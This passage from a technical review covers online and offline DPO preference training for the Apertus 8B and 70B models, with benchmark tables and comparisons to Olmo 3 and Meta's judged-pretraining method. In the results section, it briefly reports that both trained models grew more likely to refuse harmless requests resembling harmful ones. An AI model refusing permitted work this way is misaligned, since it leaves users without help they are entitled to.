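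Asking all four questions about twelve responses would take 48 judgments per prompt. For the online stage, the team switched to Qwen3.6-27B as the judge and asked it only about helpfulness. The team's instructions included correctness in helpfulness.

Xu and colleagues justify using one question by showing that the four ratings are closely related. After controlling for prompt difficulty and model strength, the ratings correlate at 0.64 to 0.75. The group calls the simplification safe, but a correlation of 0.7 means that two ratings share only about half of their variance. The choice of question could therefore change which of a policy's twelve responses to a prompt rank best and worst. The group compared the four questions on judge benchmarks but not in training runs, which would have tested the simplification directly.

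On the same benchmarks, the smaller judge did at least as well overall as the larger one. Its average accuracy was 84.0% against 77.5% on JudgeBench, 76.5% against 76.1% on RewardBench 2, and 83.3% against 79.3% on RM-Bench. The largest difference, 80.9% against 67.9%, was on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, which test whether a judge prefers substance to style. The smaller judge also fits on one node instead of four. But it was less accurate on RewardBench 2's questions about facts and safety, and it scored only 45.6% on precise instructions.

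### Instruction following in the 8B model

Despite this weakness, online DPO improved instruction following about as much as reinforcement learning with programs that check each instruction. The table shows results for training runs that started from the same supervised checkpoint. Multi-IF tests instruction following over several turns of conversation.

| Training after supervised fine-tuning | IFEval | Multi-IF |
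|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| Offline DPO | 80.0 | 77.2 |
| Online DPO | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 85.8 | 83.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, then online DPO | 89.6 | 84.5 |

Online DPO added another 3.8 points on IFEval after reinforcement learning, so the model seems to learn partly different things from the two stages. The online-only run used eight responses per prompt. Picking the best and worst of eight may be easier than the benchmark comparisons on which the judge did poorly, because the best and worst usually differ more in quality.

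Xu and colleagues attribute the gain over offline DPO to on-policy training, but the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of fresh responses because the two runs differ in several other ways. A pool of 24 other models wrote the offline responses, and the larger judge scored them with all four questions. The offline run also used a lower learning rate and a length-normalized form of the DPO loss, which divides $\beta$ by the response's length in tokens.

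In earlier runs to choose the learning rate for online DPO, a software error made the starting policy write all the responses, even as the trained policy changed. These runs were therefore offline DPO on the starting policy's own responses. The best one raised IFEval from 71.7 to 77.8, while offline DPO on the other models' responses reached only 72.6. The 6.1-point gain from the starting policy's responses is close to the 5.9 points from online DPO in the table above, although the runs started from different checkpoints.

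Much of the improvement may therefore come from the new judge or from using the policy's own responses, rather than from refreshing those responses at every update. That would fit the Danish result of Zhang and colleagues, whose successful offline run also used the starting policy's responses. It fits less well with the chat runs of Lanchantin and colleagues, where refreshing brought large gains. Repeating the faulty run from the final checkpoint, with everything else unchanged, would show how much refreshing mattered for Apertus.

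The team also took the release's learning rate from the faulty runs. A rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ raised the average benchmark score by 4.4 points, compared with 3.3 at $10^{-6}$ and 3.2 at $10^{-5}$.

### Offline DPO before online DPO

The offline settings came from a separate search on the previous Apertus model. Among 60 runs with the standard DPO loss, the ten best scored within half a point of each other and improved on the supervised model by up to 4.1 points. The length-normalized loss, with $\beta=25$, improved on it by 5.5 points. Because this loss divides by response length, $\beta=25$ is equivalent to the usual 0.1 for a 250-token response and to 0.025 for a 1,000-token response.

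On another intermediate 8B checkpoint, the team compared ways of combining the two methods. In the mixture, every online update also included 256 offline pairs. The team used the development tests, but not the held-out tests, to guide its choices.

| | Development average | Held-out average |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised checkpoint | 51.4 | 49.3 |
| Offline DPO | 54.0 | 50.8 |
| Online DPO | 54.6 | 52.0 |
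| Offline, then online | 55.4 | 53.5 |
| Mixture | 55.5 | 53.8 |

Combining the methods helped here, but when the team repeated the comparison on the final supervised checkpoints, online DPO alone did as well as the combination. The team therefore chose online DPO, the simpler recipe, for the 8B model.

At 70 billion parameters, online DPO alone produced responses that Xu and colleagues describe as short and brittle. When they first applied the 8B settings to the supervised version of the previous 70B model, the average response shrank from 280 to 160 tokens, the coding score fell from 60.5 to 44.3, and the math score fell from 27.2 to 20.7. Those settings had evidently changed the larger model too much, since a lower learning rate of $2\times10^{-6}$ and a $\beta$ of 0.25 or 0.35 kept responses at about 250 tokens and avoided the losses in coding and math.

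Reinforcement learning had already shortened the Apertus 1.5 70B model's responses from 367 to 253 tokens, which was an additional problem. The next table compares three kinds of preference training applied after that stage. Degenerate responses are broken outputs, such as endless repetition.

| | Before DPO | Offline | Online | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 54.0 | 56.1 | 55.5 | 55.6 |
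| Chat | 19.5 | 39.5 | 24.2 | 24.4 |
| Knowledge | 59.4 | 56.4 | 61.7 | 61.7 |
| Instruction following | 88.5 | 84.1 | 88.5 | 88.6 |
| Mean response length, in tokens | 253 | 501 | 231 | 242 |
| Degenerate responses | 10.6% | 10.6% | 2.2% | 1.1% |

If all eight of the policy's responses to a prompt are short, the policy learns little about writing a fuller answer, even from the best one. The offline pairs came from models with 0.5 to 675 billion parameters, and most of the chosen responses came from the largest of them. The policy could learn from these responses a fuller style that it had stopped using. But adding offline pairs to the online updates didn't restore the length, so the order, the loss or the learning rate must matter too.

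The offline stage lowered the scores for knowledge and instruction following and left the share of degenerate responses unchanged. Online DPO did better on all three measures, which is a good reason to run it second. After both stages, the released 70B model's responses averaged 495 tokens, so online training didn't undo the gain in length. Of these responses, 3.3% were degenerate.

The experiments don't show whether a gentler online stage could have worked alone. The online and mixture runs in the table used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, which had already caused trouble at this size, while the released model used half that rate. But in the earlier test, gentler settings prevented most of the shortening without lengthening responses, so online DPO alone would probably not have doubled their length.

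### Results on other tasks

The next table compares both models before and after their full preference training, which at 70B includes the offline stage.

| | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 37 development tests | 49.3 | 54.8 | 55.3 | 61.2 |
| Average of 6 held-out tests | 50.2 | 52.6 | 55.7 | 56.4 |
| AlpacaEval | 20.6 | 32.7 | 25.9 | 59.4 |
| Tool use (BFCL v3) | 39.8 | 52.9 | 43.5 | 56.0 |
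| MATH | 39.7 | 44.6 | 45.8 | 52.8 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 86.0 | 83.2 | 91.8 | 88.6 |
| Reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 69.1 | 71.1 | 75.2 | 66.7 |

The held-out averages rose much less than the development averages, and the 70B model's held-out average rose by only 0.7 points. Part of the difference arises because the held-out set has no chat or tool-use tests, where preference training helped most. The 70B model's large AlpacaEval gain may be partly due to its longer responses. Both models became more likely to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and the 70B model lost 8.5 points on BIG-Bench Hard.

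The 8B model went through one more short stage before release, which trained it to follow the project's published charter. The 70B model was released as it was after online DPO.

### The opposite order in Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI used the opposite order for Olmo 3 (November 2025), with offline DPO first and reinforcement learning last. Many of its preference pairs follow the rule from Geng and colleagues' work, which prefers a strong model's response to a weak model's without using a judge. The trainer then needs no generation or judging during DPO. The policy learns a general style from the pairs, and reinforcement learning then rewards answers that a program or another judge has checked.

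In Apertus, preference training comes last, so it can repair side effects of reinforcement learning such as short responses. But this also means that the judge's preferences shape the final model, and no later stage restores abilities that preference training weakens. Offline data can take more work to produce than online data. To build its fixed pairs, the Apertus team generated and scored 6.2 million responses, more than twice as many as in the 8B model's online run. However, other developers can reuse those pairs, whereas responses from an online run are most useful for training the policy that generated them.

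In the team's own tests, the released Apertus 8B scored 87.1 on IFEval and Olmo 3 7B scored 82.8. Olmo scored higher on MATH, 59.4 to 41.2, and on AlpacaEval, 57.3 to 47.2. These differences are weak evidence about the order of the stages, because the models also differ in their pretraining and most of their later data.

### Judged responses during pretraining

In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta (2026) move online DPO much earlier in training, to pretraining. A model at this stage normally learns to predict the next token of existing text, whatever its quality. They have the model write whole continuations and learn from a judge's comparison of them.

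The method divides a document into a passage and the 128 tokens that follow it. A stronger, fully trained model rewrites those 128 tokens to make them better or safer but leaves the passage unchanged. The model being trained can thus learn to continue an unsafe text safely, which it couldn't learn if the developers removed such texts. It also writes several continuations of its own. A judge scores these continuations, the original and the rewrite, and the best and worst become a pair for DPO.

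The judge compares every pair of candidates, and each candidate's quality score is its share of wins. With four continuations from the policy, there are six candidates and 15 pairs. The judge was either a prompted 120-billion-parameter model or a specially trained 8-billion-parameter one. Before that training, the smaller model tended to prefer continuations that felt complete over ones that fitted the passage. This bias was unhelpful because every candidate may stop after 128 tokens.

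Tan and colleagues chose DPO because it can learn from text that the policy didn't write, which they say GRPO can't. This matters most early in training, when the policy's own continuations are poor and the original or the rewrite usually wins. Pan and colleagues showed that when the policy wrote the losing text, DPO can come close to supervised training on the winning text. Training becomes more like ordinary online DPO as the policy's continuations start to win.

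Most experiments continued the pretraining of a Llama 2 model with 1.4 billion parameters. Compared with standard pretraining, the method achieved relative improvements of 36.2% in factuality and 18.5% in safety, and its continuations won up to 86.3% of quality comparisons. When the group trained the same model from scratch, the method improved safety by 14.4% and raised the quality win rate by 31.1 percentage points. The trained model was much smaller than current released models, and the method needs a strong model to rewrite and judge text throughout training. That could require a great deal of compute over the trillions of tokens in a full pretraining run.
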